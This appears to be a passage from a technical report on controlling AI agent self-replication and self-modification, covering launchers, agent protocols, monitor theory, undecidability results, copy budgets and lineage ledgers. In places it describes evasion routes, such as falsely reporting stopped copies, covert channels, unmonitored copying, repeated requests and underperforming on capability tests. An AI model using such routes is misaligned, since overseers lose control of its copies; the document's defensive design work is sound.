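A protocol rule therefore always includes a policy. Someone chose the number three, perhaps because the company had three test servers at the time, and the launcher will apply it whether or not it was a sensible choice. Someone can also change the number, so the setting needs as much protection as the launcher, because an intruder who can change 3 to 3,000 doesn't need to break the launcher.

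In his January 2000 essay "Code Is Law", the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that the internet's code regulates what people can do, beginning with TCP/IP, the protocols that carry its data. He warned that as this code changed, people could lose anonymity and free speech online without noticing that they were being regulated. An engineer who limits how many copies an AI agent can make of itself is also regulating, often without the public debate that comes before a law.

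Law also leaves room for judgement in a way that code doesn't. Someone who breaks a law can explain afterwards why it was justified, and a judge may agree, but the launcher blocks a forbidden copy before it can run. If the company's website is failing at three in the morning and a fourth copy could repair it, the launcher will still block that copy unless someone has built in an exception, and every exception is another route that an agent might misuse. Because of this drawback, protocol rules suit limits that people are willing to see applied without judgement. A ban on unapproved changes to the agent's own code is a better candidate than a tight limit on the number of copies.

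### When a published protocol binds anyone

Some protocols bind people because others have installed software that rejects whatever departs from the protocol, and a rule-breaker needs something from those others. Without that software, a published protocol is only text, like a policy. Its author can write that agents MUST NOT copy themselves, in the capitals that internet standards use for requirements, but writing this doesn't change how any computer behaves.

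Robots.txt shows what happens when nobody rejects violations. It is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically, should leave alone. Many crawlers obey it, but one that ignores it still gets the pages, because the file does not stop the server from sending them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, formally specified robots.txt in 2022, but that did not make the file more binding.

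Web certificates work differently. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust. The signature confirms that the site's cryptographic key belongs to that address. An impostor can write a false certificate but cannot forge the authority's signature, so the browser will block the connection or show a warning. The impostor would need an authority to sign the false certificate, or a user to click past the warning. In 2011, intruders broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued false certificates for Google and others. Browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

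Bitcoin applies a similar principle to people who fully control their own software. A user can rewrite a Bitcoin program to send the same coins to two sellers, but the other computers in the network keep a record of earlier payments and will not accept both. To reverse a recorded payment, an attacker would generally need more than half of the network's computing power, enough to replace the record containing that payment. Attackers did this to a smaller currency, Ethereum Classic, in 2020.

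Double-spending rules are an encouraging precedent because they hold even when a rule-breaker has changed every line of the software on their own machine. The comparison with agents is limited, because a coin that nobody else accepts is worthless, but an unrecognised copy of an agent can still write code on any machine able to run it. Others can deny the copy money, accounts and access to services by rejecting it, but that alone cannot stop it from running.

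### The 2026 Internet-Drafts for agents

Two proposals from 2026 try to write checks of this kind for agents. Both are Internet-Drafts, which individuals submitted to the IETF for discussion. Both list "Standards Track" as their goal, but neither is a standard, and each carries the usual notice that people should cite it only as work in progress. Drafts lapse after six months unless someone renews or replaces them.

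*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) deals directly with copying and self-change. The draft dates from April and expires on October 5. Each agent gets a certificate and a manifest, a signed file that lists what the agent may do. An agent may create others only if it has permission to, and must request a manifest for each one from a certificate authority. The authority must reject the request if the new agent would have any permission that its parent lacks, or if its name is already in use. Agents with certificates must refuse connections from agents without them, unless their own permissions explicitly allow it.

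If other agents applied these rules, an unregistered copy would be in the position of a website with a forged certificate. It could run, but it would get little cooperation. Three gaps remain for the coding company:

- The manifest format has no field for a maximum number of copies, so the limit of three would have to come from somewhere else.
- A copy that took the original's private key with it could present the original's certificate, and nobody could tell the two apart by the certificate alone.
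- A company can run the certificate authority for its own agents, in which case it could approve a fourth copy itself.

Larsson also lists as threats agents that create other agents beyond their permissions or repeatedly modify their own configuration. Agents must not change their own manifest, certificate or declared software components while they run. Other parties can detect an altered manifest because it no longer matches its signature. Detecting changed components depends on monitoring in the agent's runtime environment, which the company controls.

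Larsson would also treat it as a violation if a running agent tried to use build-pipeline tools, the software that assembles and releases new versions. That would be awkward for a coding agent whose job includes releasing software. Larsson concedes that an agent might avoid detection by creating other agents through channels nobody monitors, and that these controls may not hold against an agent deliberately trying to get around them.

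In *The Constitutional AI Protocol (CAP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), an engine instead checks every action that an agent requests, and every human approval, against a list of prohibitions before the system acts on it. In the version dated June 28, Sato allows the engine to run in a software library within the application, in a separate process, or in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor meant to protect code and data even from the machine's owner. Sato writes at one point that the agent cannot bypass the engine in any of these places, but elsewhere describes the library version's protection as only "probabilistic". The weaker description is right, because a library inside the application may be within the agent's reach, just as a limit in the harness may be.

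Sato lists some prohibitions as universal, such as help with genocide and terrorist financing, and others as dependent on national law, such as fraud and breaches of data protection. Neither list covers self-replication or self-modification. The engine could presumably refuse a fourth copy if someone wrote that rule, and Sato lets operators add voluntary standards. But an operator can also override those standards, so the limit of three copies would bind the company's agent but not the company.

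## Which prohibitions can be enforced by watching and blocking actions

The launcher can refuse to start a fourth copy because it can recognise the request when it arrives. Many of the written bans do not describe an event that can be recognised in this way. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules a program can enforce by watching another program and blocking its actions, and most of their results are decades old.

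### Rules that a finite record can break

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) asks what a monitor can enforce if it can only follow a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Reference monitors, firewalls and most operating system protections work this way. Such a monitor can base its decisions on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

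Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

- It judges each run of the program on its own, without reference to other runs that might have happened.
- A violation is final. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does afterwards can put that right.
- Every violation occurs at some definite step. Even if a run goes on for ever, a finite opening part of it already breaks the rule.

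Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, in the narrow sense that a specified bad thing must never happen, such as the agent opening the payroll file. The rule "every copy must eventually shut down" is not a safety property, because a copy that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow, so no finite record is enough to establish a violation. A limit makes the rule enforceable. If no copy may take more than 10,000 steps, the monitor can stop each copy before step 10,001.

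Rules about the flow of information can't be enforced by watching and blocking actions for another reason. A secret has influenced a message if a different secret would have led to a different message. A monitor can't check this because it observes only the run that took place, and the check requires comparing that run with others in which the secret was different.

A monitor can refuse a step and let the agent try something else instead of terminating it. Schneider treats the two responses as essentially equivalent, and the launcher refuses a step when it returns an error. Two monitors running side by side enforce both of their rules, so the company can count copies with one small program and check approved code with another.

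### The three-copy rule as an automaton

Schneider's standard form for these rules is the security automaton. It has a set of states, a starting state, a list of events it can receive, and a table that gives the next state for each allowed combination of state and event. If a combination is not in the table, the monitor blocks the event.

The three-copy rule needs a single variable, *n*, the number of live copies, which starts at 0:

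- On a request to start a copy, if *n* is less than 3, allow it and add 1 to *n*.
- When a copy stops, subtract 1 from *n*.
- On any other event, leave *n* unchanged.

The automaton has no entry for a start request when *n* is 3, so the monitor blocks the request.

| Event | *n* before | Response | *n* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to start copy A | 0 | Allow | 1 |
| Request to start copy B | 1 | Allow | 2 |
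| A edits a file | 2 | Allow | 2 |
| Request to start copy C | 2 | Allow | 3 |
| Request to start copy D | 3 | Block | 3 |
| B stops | 3 | Record | 2 |
| Second request to start copy D | 2 | Allow | 3 |

Without the monitor, the first request for D would have broken the rule by letting four copies run at once, and stopping D a second later would not have undone the violation. The automaton has only four states, so an engineer can check every combination of state and event by hand, which is the kind of complete analysis Anderson wanted for a reference monitor.

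Schneider assumes that the program cannot alter the automaton's variables and that the automaton's input matches what happens. For the launcher, accurate input is probably harder to ensure. If the agent reports which copies have stopped, it can obtain a fourth copy by falsely reporting that B has stopped. The reports should therefore come from the machines that run the copies. If one of those machines crashes without sending a report, the launcher keeps counting its copies and refuses new ones that would have been within the limit.

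An automaton can also store more than a number. One of Schneider's examples has two states and blocks all messages once a program has read a file. A company could use the same design to stop anything leaving a machine after an agent has read the weights file. Another of his automata stores sets of users, objects and rights, and describes an access-control system. An automaton that stored each agent's lineage could enforce a rule that copies may not start copies of their own.

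### Events that a monitor can see but not block

A monitor can observe some events that it cannot block, such as the passing of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes these from controllable events, which a monitor can block.

Two rules illustrate which prohibitions a monitor can enforce. The first forbids logging in for three units of time after a failure. A monitor can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing, but it can enforce this rule by blocking logins. The second rule requires a delivery within three units of time after each request. The monitor can't enforce this one, because the violation occurs when time runs out, and it can't block the passing of time. In this setting, a rule is enforceable only if every violation comes about through an event that the monitor controls.

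A rule that an agent must report each new copy to an engineer within an hour has the same form as the delivery rule. The monitor cannot write the report for the agent or stop the deadline from passing. The company can get most of what it wants by instead forbidding the agent to start another copy until it has reported the last one. The monitor then only has to block start requests made before that report.

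Basin and colleagues list administrative changes, such as granting someone a new role, among the events that most monitors can observe but not control. Suppose three copies are running and an engineer lowers the limit to two. That change, which the launcher could not block, immediately breaks a rule that the number of copies must never exceed the current limit. It does not break a rule that no copy may start while the number running is at or above the limit.

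Basin and colleagues prove that a program can determine whether a rule is enforceable if an automaton with finitely many states can express the rule, and they show how to generate the monitor from the rule. The three-copy rule is one such rule. For rules in a richer notation, known as context-free languages, no program can determine enforceability in every case.

### "Never become more capable"

An agent's capability is how well it would do on many possible tasks, but a monitor observes only the task the agent is doing. A ban on becoming more capable therefore does not meet Schneider's condition that whether a run breaks a rule must depend on that run alone.

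The company could instead examine each new version of the agent before letting it start, but a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953 limits this approach. If some programs have a property that depends on what they do, not on how their code is written, and other programs lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply the theorem to self-improvement. They give each program a score that depends only on its behaviour and set a pass mark that some programs reach and others do not. No general procedure can then tell which programs reach it.

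The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining for every program whether it will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do. For any program Q, someone could write a new agent that first runs Q, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like an agent already known to reach the pass mark. The new agent reaches the pass mark if Q finishes and falls below it if Q runs forever, because it then never gets to act. A perfect capability checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

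People can still prove things about a particular agent, and the theorem does not apply to a test with fixed tasks and a time limit, because a computer can run the test. The company could refuse to start any version that scores above a ceiling. But that rule would restrict only the test score, and the agent might have improved at something the test leaves out or might do badly on purpose.

A ban written into a self-modifying agent's own code is also unreliable. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a program that can rewrite all of its code can also rewrite any safeguard there, including the part that evaluates proposed changes.

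The company's rule about approved hashes avoids these difficulties because it does not mention capability and leaves the judgement to an engineer.

### "Never cause a copy to run anywhere"

A ban on causing a copy to run anywhere describes an event, but that event may happen where there is no monitor. An agent could rent a server with someone else's account, email a script to a person who runs it, or leave instructions in a public code repository for another agent to follow. Schneider warns that an automaton that forbids sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. The same applies to "start a copy", and no list of ways to do that on other people's machines could be complete.

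The computer scientist Butler Lampson described the general difficulty in 1973 as the confinement problem, which is how to let a program work on private data and be certain that it cannot pass any of the data to an outsider. Even without network access or shared files, a program can keep the processor busy for one second to signal a 1 and leave it idle for one second to signal a 0. Another program on the same machine can read the message by measuring its own speed. Lampson called such routes covert channels.

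How much a covert channel matters depends on what the agent has to send. At one byte per parameter, a model with 9 billion parameters is 72 billion bits, which would take about 23 years to send at 100 bits per second. A harness and a set of instructions might take up 20 kilobytes, which the same channel could carry in less than half an hour. Slow leaks are therefore little threat to secret weights. But if the weights are already on a public site, the agent only needs to send out the harness and instructions.

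### Programs that print themselves

Self-copying programs can be written in any general-purpose programming language. This follows from the second recursion theorem, which the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. A more drastic restriction, giving agents a language in which nobody can write such programs, would therefore require a language that isn't general-purpose.

Let *f* be any computable procedure that turns one program into another. Kleene proved that some program *e* behaves the same as *f*(*e*). Now let *f* turn each program *x* into a program that prints the text of *x*. Then *e* behaves like a program that prints the text of *e*, so *e* prints its own text.

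Such a program does not need to read its own file. It contains a template of itself as data, along with instructions to fill in the template with the template. An English version would be:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Following this instruction produces a copy of it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang note that the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has the same structure. One part builds whatever a blueprint describes, another copies the blueprint, and a controller runs both and attaches the copy to the new machine.

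A detector for self-copying programs cannot be perfect either. Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, gave a simple argument for this in the 1980s. A program can run the detector on itself and spread only if the result is "not a virus", so whichever result the detector gives is wrong.

Kleene's theorem guarantees that self-copying programs exist in every general-purpose language, but it doesn't imply that any particular agent can copy itself, or that a language model can output its own weights. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang find no established evidence that deployed models can access their own weights, which are far larger than the amount of text a model can process at once. But an agent with a command line and access to the weights file can copy the file with an ordinary command.

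A workable limit therefore has to restrict resources and effects. A program that prints its own code produces only text, which does nothing until it gets a processor and memory. A launcher or a cloud company can refuse to supply those, whatever language the program is written in.

### Whether a permission can leak

Even if every request passes through the launcher, a series of permitted steps may lead to a result nobody intended. Suppose agents can start helpers, give them some of their own permissions, and take permissions back. The company would like to know in advance whether a coding agent could ever gain permission to approve new code.

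Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question using a table of rights. Each row stands for a subject, such as a running program, and each column for an object, which is anything subjects can have rights over, including other subjects. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. The system has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a few elementary operations. Each operation adds or removes a right, or creates or deletes a subject or an object.

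A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues proved that whether a given right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every system. (They call a system "safe" if the right cannot leak, which is a different use of the word from Schneider's.)

Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of cells. Each cell has its own subject in the table, and that subject owns the subject for the next cell. Special rights record the symbol in each cell, the machine's position and its current state. Each command carries out one step of the machine and creates a new subject when the machine moves past the last cell used so far. The right in question appears only if the machine reaches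 its final state, so an algorithm that could predict every leak would also solve the halting problem.

Creating new subjects supplies the endless tape. Without it, the table cannot grow and has finitely many possible contents, so a computer could in principle check them all. In a system of agents, every new instance is a new subject, so replication is one of the abilities that can make the question undecidable. Limiting the number of agents and files that exist at the same time makes the question decidable, which is a reason to limit copies that is separate from concerns about runaway growth.

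The finite problem can still be enormous. Three agents, ten columns and five kinds of right allow 2<sup>150</sup> possible tables, or about 10<sup>45</sup>. Harrison and colleagues showed that the problem without creation belongs to a class whose hardest cases probably take exponential time.

They also found an algorithm for systems in which each command performs only one operation. Few useful systems qualify, because starting an agent and giving it one permission takes two operations.

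Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, neither of which overturns its main result:

- The analysis of single-operation commands assumed that deletions make no difference. Under the paper's own definition, however, a right leaks if an agent loses it and then gets it back, and that cannot happen without the deletion. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof.
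- The 1976 paper claimed that its general question could stand in for a narrower one, whether a right can leak to one particular object. The argument for this fails in several cases, such as when the object does not exist yet. Tripunitara and Li showed by another route that the narrower question is undecidable too.

They also recommend a more natural definition, in which a right leaks only if it appears somewhere it was absent at the start. This is closer to what the company wants to know about its agents, but whether a right can leak in this sense is still undecidable.

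*The Schematic Protection Model* (Sandhu, 1988) gives a more useful positive result. In this model, every subject has a permanent type, such as "coding agent" or "test agent", and a fixed list specifies which types may create which. Sandhu proved that the leak question is decidable if the list contains no cycles, such as coding agents that create test agents that create coding agents.

Sandhu allows one exception, for self-replication. A subject may create another subject of its own type if the child starts with no right that its creator lacks. If the creator receives a right over the child, it must also receive the same right over itself. Otherwise, the child could interact with other subjects in ways that its creator cannot.

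The proof replaces an endless family tree with a finite one. Each subject creates one child of every other type it may create, and those children do the same. The process ends because there are no cycles among different types. A child of its creator's own type can do nothing that the creator could not, so the creator can stand in for that child and all its descendants. That leaves a fixed set of subjects, and a program can calculate which rights could pass between them. Sandhu assumes the worst case, in which all subjects cooperate, and this seems sensible for copies of the same model.

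The conditions matter because the question becomes undecidable again if arbitrary circles are allowed, as Sandhu (1991) reports in *Expressive Power of the Schematic Protection Model*. Larsson's draft protocol for agents has a rule much like Sandhu's, which forbids a new agent from having any permission its parent lacks. With suitable limits on who may create whom and how permissions can move afterwards, such a rule would let a company prove in advance which permissions any number of descendants could obtain.

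### Refusing whatever a check cannot prove safe

The undecidability theorems all concern checks that must always give the right answer. They do not rule out a cautious check that allows an action only if it can prove the action harmless. Its only mistake is to refuse some harmless actions.

Harrison and colleagues compare the leak question to a problem in the design of programming languages. No algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, meaning that some text has two possible readings. But any grammar that passes a test called LR(k) is unambiguous, and most programming languages have grammars that pass. A grammar that fails may or may not be ambiguous. In 1976, they thought an equally useful test for permissions would be very difficult to find. Sandhu's conditions may provide one. He conjectured that every realistic system can be rewritten to meet them, and reported that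 he had been unable to construct a counterexample.

Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to programs. Whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it obeys the rule, and the receiving computer checks the proof before running the program. Schneider notes that the computer then does not need to monitor the program while it runs. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it is mechanical, so it does not matter who wrote it. An agent could propose a new tool for itself with a proof that the tool never starts another program, and the launcher could accept the tool without trusting the agent.

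A cautious check also refuses some harmless work. Schneider points out that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces a looser one too, but the strictest rule would not let the program run at all. How much harmless work a cautious rule blocks varies a great deal with the ban it replaces.

| Ban | Cautious rule | Harmless act that the rule also blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Never become more capable | No version may start without an approved hash | Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's code |
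| Never pass on the weights | Nothing may leave the machine after the agent has read the weights file | Reporting that a backup of the file succeeded |
| Never let permissions leak to a descendant | No circles among the types that can create each other | A test agent starting a coding agent to repair a fault |
| Never cause a copy to run anywhere | The agent may not communicate with anything outside a sealed machine | Almost any task that involves the web or other people |

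Requiring an approved hash is a small burden for a company that changes its agent once a week, but a much larger one if the agent is supposed to improve its own tools all day. Sealing off the machine would make most commercial agents useless, though it may suit a laboratory testing a dangerous one.

Requiring proof that each change is beneficial would be even more restrictive. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-improving program, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite will serve its goal. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report that the developers of practical self-improving systems have given up on such proofs and rely on test results instead. If a regulator required a comparable proof that each change was harmless, most self-modification would probably stop, because nobody could supply the proofs.

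## Limiting how many copies an agent can start

A small company that starts all its agents in one place can limit their number with a counter in the launcher. In larger systems, agents run on many machines and start helpers that start helpers of their own. Their number can grow out of control even if a person or a program judges each request to start a copy and refuses most of them.

### Approving each start separately

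Suppose every agent asks to start *b* copies and the approver grants each request with probability *p*. An agent then starts *m* = *bp* copies on average. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) treats this as a branching process, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson used in the 1870s to study how families die out. If *m* is at most 1, the copying is certain to stop eventually, except when every agent starts exactly one copy. If *m* is greater than 1, the copying may go on forever.

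The chance of that follows from a short equation. Let *s* be the probability that an agent's line of descendants never ends. A single request leads to an endless line with probability *ps*, because the approver has to grant it and the new copy's own line has to be endless. The agent's line ends only if none of its *b* requests has this result, so

*s* = 1 − (1 − *ps*)<sup>*b*</sup>

If *bp* is at most 1, the only solution is *s* = 0. Above 1 there is also a positive solution, which gives the actual probability. Takashita simulated the process and counted a run as an escape if it reached 100,000 agents. The results for *b* = 8 are close to those the equation predicts:

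| Requests granted | Average copies per agent (*m*) | Runs that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.9 | 0% |
| 14% | 1.1 | 21% |
| 19% | 1.5 | 65% |
| 38% | 3 | 97% |

An approver who refuses 86% of requests therefore still loses control about one time in five. The approver may have little time to notice, because at *m* = 3 the population reached 100,000 in a median of 11 generations. Takashita adds that an operator who approves "only the reasonable ones" has chosen a value of *p* without measuring it.

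Takashita concludes that refusing requests is not enough when *m* is above the threshold and is unnecessary when *m* is below it. The second claim is misleading because the refusals keep *m* below the threshold. If the approver in the table's top row granted every request, *m* would be 8.

The model also treats *b* as fixed, although the agent controls it. If the approver grants 10% of requests and each agent makes eight, *m* is 0.8 and the copying stops. If agents respond to refusals by asking again, until each has made 30 requests, *m* rises to 3 at the same approval rate, and the copying never stops about 95% of the time.

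Takashita acknowledges another weakness: the model assumes approvals are independent. An approver who remembers past refusals and rejects repeated requests would do better than the model predicts. But copies of the same agent will probably write very similar requests, and an automatic approver may respond to all of them in the same way. In the extreme case, it grants either every request or none. With *p* at 11%, the copying would then escape 11% of the time, whereas the model predicts zero risk.

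A limit on the total number of starts avoids these problems. Takashita simulated a population with *m* = 2, which escapes 90% of the time without a cap, and found that none of the runs escaped under a cap of 4,096 starts. The cap guarantees this result, because 4,096 starts can't produce 100,000 agents. It therefore works whatever the values of *b* and *p*, and whether or not approvals are independent.

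### A budget that agents can divide but not increase

A cap requires every machine to consult the same counter before each start. A budget can impose a similar limit while letting agents pass parts of it on to their copies. It needs four rules:

- The first agent receives *B* units, recorded in a ledger that no agent can edit.
- Every live agent must hold at least *c* units.
- An agent that starts a copy must give it units from its own holding.
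- No agent can create units.

If *n* living agents each hold at least *c* units, and together they cannot hold more than *B*, then *n* is at most *B*/*c*. With *B* = 100 and *c* = 5, no more than 20 agents can be alive at once, no matter how often or how persuasively they ask.

The first agent could reach that limit by starting 19 copies with 5 units each. If instead every agent repeatedly starts a copy and gives it half its units, the process stops at 16 agents with 6 or 7 units each. None of them can start another copy, because an agent needs at least 10 units to leave itself and the copy with 5 each.

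These rules do not limit the total number of agents created. If a copy's units go back to its parent when it retires, an agent with 10 units can give 5 to a helper, take them back when it finishes, and start another. It could do this a million times with only two agents running at once. That may be fine for a service that runs for years, but not if the concern is how much the copies do in total.

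The system can also limit the total number of starts by destroying some units at each one. If each start destroys one unit, 100 − *k* units are left after *k* starts. Each start must leave at least two live agents with 5 units each, so *k* cannot exceed 90. The maximum number of agents alive at once also falls from 20 to 16, because 16 agents need 80 units and the 15 starts that produced them destroy another 15. A seventeenth agent would raise the units required to 101. When the budget runs out, someone outside the system has to decide whether to issue a new one.

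Tokens work this way without any special rule, because an agent cannot get back the tokens it has used. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a token budget that all sub-agents share in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex aborts the work when they have used up the budget, which is 100,000 tokens in Vaughan's example.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, propose a rule that the budgets an agent gives its helpers may not add up to more than its own. They suggest holding back 10 to 15% as a reserve and returning whatever a helper does not spend to a shared pool. They compared eight popular agent frameworks and found that none had a rule of this kind for delegated work. They also cite a 2025 incident in which two of a company's research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

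Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, with three agents working on each, and counted no violations. In one trial, however, an agent with a 40,000-token budget used 56,000 tokens before the system stopped it. The system can count the tokens in a model call only when the call ends, so a single long call can exceed the limit. The violation count therefore covers how the system divided the budget, not how many tokens the agents used. Starting an agent does not cause this problem, because the amount to deduct is known beforehand. For tokens, the ledger could reserve the most that a call might use before the call begins.

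Budgets may also make agents less useful. In another experiment with 70 programming problems, Ye and Tan's agents used 90% fewer tokens when they had a budget and a lower limit on the number of attempts, but they solved 53% of the problems instead of 60%. The difference in problems solved was not statistically significant, though 70 problems may be too few to detect a real loss.

### Depth limits in Codex, OpenClaw and Claude Code

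Commercial products mostly use simpler limits. A depth limit restricts how many generations of helpers an agent can have. At a depth of 1, an agent can start helpers, but they cannot start any of their own. A depth limit alone does not limit the number of agents, because one agent could start a thousand direct helpers. Products therefore combine it with a limit on width.

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a page of the Codex documentation, Codex by default allows six open agent threads at once and a depth of 1. The user can change both limits in a configuration file. OpenAI advises against raising the depth without a specific need, because a broad instruction to delegate can then start repeated rounds of new agents. The limit on open threads would still apply, but the total cost would be harder to predict.

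The documentation of OpenClaw describes a limit of a different kind. Each agent can have at most five active children by default, and an agent's children don't use up the places of the agent that started it. The possible total therefore depends heavily on the depth setting:

| Maximum depth | Agents alive at once, with five children each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 | 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 |
| 3 | 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 |

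Changing the depth setting also affects agents that are already running. Raising it gives some of them the tools to start more agents.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can turn off delegation to sub-agents by denying the agent the tool for it, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Requests from sub-agents count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, but those limits exist for billing and capacity, not to control copying.

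None of these settings binds the user, or an agent that can edit the file containing them.

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose replacing the depth limit with a rule that a sub-agent starting another must declare which part of its work it will hand over and which part it will keep. If it would keep nothing, the program running the agents rejects the request. This is meant to prevent endless chains in which each agent passes on its whole task. Ehrlich and Blackman saw no runaway delegation in their tests and argue that every chain must end, because each agent has less to do than the one before. But an agent could keep a trivial part of the task and pass on the rest, so chains could still become very long. The rule also doesn't limit the number of copies, because it exempts the first agent and sub-agents that work in parallel.

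### Shrinking permissions and lineage records

A copy with few permissions can do less harm than one with many. In Codex, sub-agents inherit the sandbox settings of the session that started them, unless the user defines a more restricted type of agent. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that permissions can only shrink from one agent to the next. Each agent has lists of permitted resources, action types and data classes, and a list of forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending external email.

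When an agent starts a helper, a program outside the model works out the helper's lists. The helper may use only what is on both its parent's lists and the standard lists for its role, and it inherits every forbidden combination from both. For example, suppose a coding agent may use a repository and a test server, and the standard lists for testers allow the test server and a bug tracker. A tester started by the coding agent may use only the test server. Muruaga also sets ceilings on six quantities, including depth, irreversible actions and computing cost, and agents further down the chain can never have higher ceilings than those above them.

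Muruaga proves that a helper can never do more damage than its parent could, provided that each helper also inherits the record of what its parent has already used up. The paper also tests 99 delegation scenarios, with chains two to eight agents deep. Sandhu's theorem about leaking permissions relies on a similar condition. However, Muruaga's result compares each helper only with its parent, so it does not limit how many helpers an agent starts or what they could do together.

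To enforce limits on a whole family of agents, a system needs a lineage record, which shows which agent started which. The record lets the system charge a helper's spending to the right budget, and it lets an operator who discovers that one agent has gone wrong find all its descendants. The record has to be outside the agents' control, or an agent could claim a different parent. In *AESP* (Jian Sheng Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, each agent has an identity certificate signed by its human owner, and chains of delegation can be at most five agents deep. Wang notes that the protocol's guarantees do not hold if an agent can reach the signing functions directly.

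### Zhu and Wang's protocol for forking and replacement

*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, October 2026) combines budgets, permissions and lineage in one protocol. It starts from a case in which every separate check succeeds. An agent's grant lets it spend up to 100 units and occupy one slot on a production system. The agent produces two modified versions of itself, and a reviewer confirms that each stays within the original's limits. If both inherit the original's grant, together they can spend 200 units and occupy two slots. They may also be able to combine their permissions. If one version can read sensitive data and the other can send data outside, together they can leak it, even if nobody authorised that combination.

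In Zhu and Wang's protocol, a ledger outside the agents' control records how much authority each one holds. An enforcement point that they call a broker checks every protected action, such as a payment, against the ledger at the moment the action takes effect. The ledger tracks "generations". A generation is one authorised lifetime of an agent, with its own serial number, a single parent and a complete list of ancestors, so two runs of identical code count as two generations. Authority can change hands in four ways:

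- To replace an agent, the ledger permanently deactivates the old generation and activates the new one in a single step. A crash cannot leave both active or neither. While the ledger prepares the change, the old generation cannot start any new spending.
- To fork an agent, the ledger deactivates it and divides what is left of its budget among two or more children. Each permission goes to at most one child. The parent does not continue alongside its children, so an agent that wants to go on coordinating the work has to do so as one of them.
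- To revoke an agent, the ledger marks its entry as cancelled. Every descendant has that entry in its list of ancestors, so the broker refuses its next protected action. Nobody has to find the descendants first, and one that was offline at the time gets the same refusal when it reconnects.
- To roll back to an earlier version, the ledger creates a new generation that runs the old code. It needs new approval and can receive only what the current generation has left, not what the earlier version once had.

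Here is how a grant of 100 units might fare, with G0 as the first generation:

| Step | Live generations | Spent in total | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| G0 receives the grant | G0 | 0 | 100 |
| G0 spends 25 | G0 | 25 | 75 |
| G0 forks into G1 and G2 | G1 (40), G2 (35) | 25 | 75 |
| G1 spends 30 | G1 (10), G2 (35) | 55 | 45 |
| The operator rolls G1 back to G0's code, as G3 | G2 (35), G3 (10) | 55 | 45 |
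| The operator revokes G0 | None | 55 | 0 |

G3 runs the same code as G0 but has 10 units instead of 100. It loses those units when the operator revokes G0, because G3 descends from G0 through G1.

After a revocation, the agent's work can continue only once no generation under the old grant is active and an authority independent of the agent has issued a new grant. A separate ceiling on the whole population stays in force, so a new grant cannot raise the total that live agents may hold. A party that the agent does not control must approve any successor the agent proposes, and several accounts under the same control do not count as independent.

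Zhu and Wang prove that the protocol's limits hold after every step, that a fork creates no authority, and that the descendants of a revoked agent cannot carry out new protected actions. They also prove that an old generation and its replacement can never both act, that a rollback restores nothing, and that no agent can activate itself.

These proofs depend on ten demanding assumptions about the surrounding system. Every security-relevant action must pass through the broker, and the system must classify actions and add up their effects correctly. Records must be authentic and permanent. Each new generation must have a registered parent before it becomes active. Every change to the ledger must happen completely or not at all, approvers must really be independent, and a request that arrives twice must be charged only once. The last two assumptions are that the ledger accepts only transfers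 that stay within the limits and checks for revocation at every step. These two nearly restate some of the conclusions, so the proofs mainly show that the rules are consistent and leave no gaps between them.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 cases, 14 that it should allow and 18 that it should refuse. They ran each case through two command interfaces, and all 64 decisions were correct. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 runs. It rejected all 28 records in which they had changed an important fact and recalculated the surrounding hashes to hide the change. They interrupted the replacement of an agent at 16 points, and each time the system recovered to either the complete old state or the complete new one. They also tried 32 orders of events in which two successors competed to replace the same agent, and only one succeeded each time.

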